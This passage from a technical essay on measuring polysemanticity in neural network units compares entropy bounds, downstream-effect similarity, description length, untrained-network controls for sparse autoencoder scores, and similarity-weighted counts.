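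Estimating the entropy of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions is difficult, so they calculate an upper limit. Let Σ be the covariance of the embeddings, which records how much they vary in each direction and how the directions vary together. No distribution with that covariance has a higher entropy than a bell curve, whose entropy is

½ log₂ det(2π*e*Σ).

Pimentel and colleagues compared their estimate with the number of senses WordNet lists for each word. The correlation was 0.40 in English but between 0.06 and 0.25 in five other languages, with Finnish the lowest. They note that BERT and WordNet may both be worse in those languages, so the low correlations don't necessarily mean the method is flawed. The estimate also rises with word frequency, which predicted it better than the number of senses did in every language except English. Anyone who adapts the method to units should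 check whether it mostly measures how often a unit is active.

A worse problem for units is that the upper limit is loose when a word has several unrelated meanings, as Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the embeddings vary along only one direction and form two equal, tight clusters whose centers are 20 standard deviations apart. The true entropy is one bit higher than for a single cluster, because there are two meanings. The bell-curve formula adds 3.3 bits, as if there were ten meanings. If the clusters are ten times further apart, it adds as many bits as a hundred meanings would. Polysemantic units are supposed to have tight groups that are far apart, so the formula would exaggerate most for the clearest cases. By contrast, the similarity-weighted count of two concepts can never exceed 2, however different they are.

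Pimentel and colleagues had a good test of whether their measure was useful. They reasoned that if a word is ambiguous, speakers should compensate by giving more informative contexts, which make the word easier to guess. They found this relationship in all 18 languages studied, with correlations from −0.31 to −0.55. They used BERT to estimate both ambiguity and ease of guessing, which may inflate the correlations, but when they measured ambiguity with WordNet's senses instead, a weaker relationship remained in five of six languages. Filus and Pokuciński test latents in a similar way, by deleting the ones most important for a class and measuring how much a classifier's accuracy falls. When the embedding model is CLIP, their score predicts this drop better than the MonoSemanticity score does. A measure that predicts something other than human opinions about similarity is less likely to simply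 reproduce the human vocabulary.

### Similarity from downstream effects

Researchers could instead base *Z* on how two inputs affect later layers, with a similarity near 1 if their effects are the same and near 0 if their effects are unrelated.

Suvorikova and colleagues' causal similarity is a published example, although it compares SAE latents rather than the inputs of one unit. For each pair of latents, they remove each one's contribution separately, record how the network's output changes, and average the agreement between the two changes over many inputs. Removing an inactive latent changes nothing, so if two latents are never active on the same input, at least one of the changes is always zero and their causal similarity is exactly zero. Latents for labradors and poodles would have no similarity if no picture contained both, even if the network used them in the same way. With this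 measure as *Z*, a unit that responded to dogs in general would have as many meanings as there were breeds.

One repair is to remove the unit while the network processes an image of a fork, remove it again for a spoon, and compare the two changes in output. This works only if there is enough processing between the unit and the output. In a classifier's last hidden layer, the only remaining step is a weighted sum that gives each label its score, so a unit always pushes the scores in the same direction, by an amount proportional to its activation. Every pair of inputs that activates the unit then has a similarity of 1, and every unit in the layer has exactly one meaning by this measure. Even Unit 55 would have one meaning if it were in such a layer, because it would raise the scores of the same labels for a cat as for a car.

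Comparing everything the network does with the two inputs, rather than only what the unit contributes, gives the opposite result. In a classifier that separates dog breeds, this comparison again makes a general dog unit look as mixed as unit 55.

Both versions ignore names and take similarity from the network. They disagree because one measures what the unit does and the other measures what information the network carries when the unit is active. An intermediate option is to compare the activations a few layers later. That might match people's idea of relatedness better, but the scale of similarity would then depend on which layer was chosen.

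### Description length

A different kind of measure is the length, in bits, of the shortest description of a unit's behavior. The description lists the concepts that activate the unit and any exceptions. In a language with 64 basic concepts, identifying one concept takes 6 bits, since 2⁶ = 64. With 1,000 test pictures, identifying one as an exception takes about 10 bits. Describing a unit that responds to two concepts therefore takes 12 bits, while describing one that responds to a single concept but misses five of its pictures takes about 6 + 5 × 10 = 56 bits.

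Adding bits for each exception discourages labels that are too broad, and adding bits for each concept discourages long lists of narrow ones. Random responses provide a natural baseline. If a unit responded to 100 of the 1,000 pictures with no pattern, even the most efficient list of those pictures would usually need about 464 bits, so a unit whose responses can be described in 12 bits is clearly following some pattern.

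Description length also partly answers the problem of "catomobile". Without the word, describing a unit for cat faces and car fronts takes 12 bits. With it, the description takes 18 bits, 12 to define the word and 6 to use it. The word saves space only if it describes at least three units. "Cutlery" takes 18 bits to define as knives, forks and spoons, and saves space from the second unit onward. By this measure, a new concept is worth adding if it describes enough units, whether or not people find it natural. This could go against common sense, because "dog or car" would be worth adding if enough of InceptionV1's dog units carry the same mixture of dogs and cars.

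Peng and colleagues use "description length" to mean the largest number of features that any input needs, not a number of bits. Their uniqueness theorem concerns a whole layer's activations, so it doesn't give the number of bits needed to describe a single unit.

The result can depend on the language. If "cutlery" is a basic concept, describing unit A takes 6 bits and describing unit B takes 12. If the language has only separate concepts for knives, forks and spoons, A takes 18 bits and B still takes 12, so their order reverses, as it did with the simple count.

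There is a limit to how much the language can matter. Suppose a dictionary of *c* bits, written in the first language, defines everything in the second. Anyone who has a description in the second language can put the dictionary in front of it and get a valid description in the first. The shortest description in the first language is therefore at most *c* bits longer than the shortest one in the second. The same argument works in the other direction with a second dictionary. However complicated the thing described is, changing the language changes the length by no more than the longer of the two dictionaries. (Both languages must allow people to define new terms.)

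For one unit, this guarantee is almost useless. If a dictionary defines 10,000 concepts at 50 bits each, *c* is 500,000 bits, while describing the unit takes only 12. The theorem therefore allows the unit's description to be thousands of times longer in one language than in another. Spread over GPT-2's roughly 307,000 neurons, the same dictionary adds less than 2 bits per neuron. Two researchers with very different vocabularies should therefore roughly agree on how complicated GPT-2's neurons are on average, but they may disagree about any particular neuron.

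In practice, dictionaries between human languages may be shorter than this. Peng and colleagues mention Swadesh lists, which contain concepts that essentially every language has a word for, such as "knee", "red" and "to drink". The length of a dictionary between English and a network's own features is less clear.

Description length doesn't meet every requirement either. It treats nearly identical concepts as if they were unrelated. Splitting poetry into sonnets and haiku adds 6 bits to unit B's description, the same as splitting it into two unrelated things, unless enough units use "poetry" to justify the bits needed to define it. If the number of bits for a concept depends on the length of its English name, renaming it also changes the score. No program can find the shortest possible description in general, so researchers have to search a limited set of formulas, like the ones Mu and Andreas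 built from AND, OR and NOT. Those formulas can't define a new word and reuse it, so the guarantee about changing languages no longer applies.

### The untrained-network control

A score can meet the requirements about splitting and renaming and still fail to distinguish a trained network from one that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether common scores for SAEs have this problem.

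They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of each model in which they had replaced the learned parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a further control, they kept the trained model but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so the input carried no consistent information.

A language model then wrote an explanation of what activated each of 100 latents per SAE. The researchers scored each explanation by giving it to a language model with texts in which some tokens were marked, and asking which texts had marks on tokens that activated the latent. In many settings, latents from the randomized models scored about as well as latents from the trained ones. When the token vectors were inconsistent, scores fell to about chance. The gap between trained and randomized models was wider in small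 models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separate trained from random one-layer models.

A random network still receives a different vector for each token and passes some version of it along, so an SAE can learn latents that are easy to explain because each responds to only one token, such as "the" or "Tuesday". Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, which is lower when the activation is concentrated on fewer tokens. Entropy was generally lower in the randomized models, and it rose from layer to layer only in the trained one.

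Perhaps unexpectedly, the untrained control network is less polysemantic than the trained one by a count based on token entropy. Heap and colleagues note that the SAE may be accurately capturing the simple things a random network does, in which case the low count is correct. A low count therefore doesn't show that training produced clean concepts. The difference between the trained and randomized networks' scores is what reflects learning, and here it suggests that training produced latents that combine several tokens under something more abstract.

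The inputs may also explain part of the result. According to Heap and colleagues, Karvonen and others found that for chess games, SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. In text, a single token often corresponds to a recognizable concept, whereas an important chess concept such as a fork is a relation between several pieces. An untrained network would therefore be less likely to pass a control on chess games by accident.

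Randomizing the data, as Gupta and Kumar do, shows whether a unit's inputs have more structure than chance would produce. But a unit's inputs can have plenty of structure even in an untrained network, so a thorough study would report comparisons with both randomized data and an untrained network.

### What stays relative

All of these measures still depend on the inputs. If 99% of unit B's strong responses are to dice and 1% to poetry, its similarity-weighted count falls from 1.82 to about 1.03, below A's 1.15. That could happen just because the test set contains many dice and hardly any poems. No set of inputs is neutral, but the network's training data and the data people will use it on are reasonable choices for different purposes.

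Someone must also choose what counts as similar. Leinster describes the ecological measures as almost completely neutral about what similarity means. It could be genetic, or the share of traits that two species have in common. Leinster and Cobbold accept that this makes diversity subjective, because it depends on which characteristics matter to the person asking. One community can be genetically more diverse than another but functionally less diverse, and this difference is informative rather than contradictory. Likewise, a unit could be mixed when similarity is measured with CLIP but uniform when it is measured with the network's own representations, as the unit that responds to toy windmills and dogs' ears seems to be.

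A choice of similarity is easier to argue about than a list of concepts, because one can calculate how much it would have to change before the conclusion did. Let *a* be the similarity between two kinds of cutlery and *b* the similarity between dice and poetry. Unit A's count is 3/(1 + 2*a*) and unit B's is 2/(1 + *b*), so B is the more mixed unit whenever

*a* > (1 + 3*b*)/4.

With *b* at 0.1, the threshold is 0.325, so two people who rate the similarity of forks and spoons at 0.8 and 0.5 will still agree about which unit is more polysemantic.

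The scale has the same status. B stays ahead of A up to a scale of about 6.2, and a researcher can report that range without claiming that any one scale is correct. For some pairs of units, the range will be so narrow that the comparison isn't worth making.
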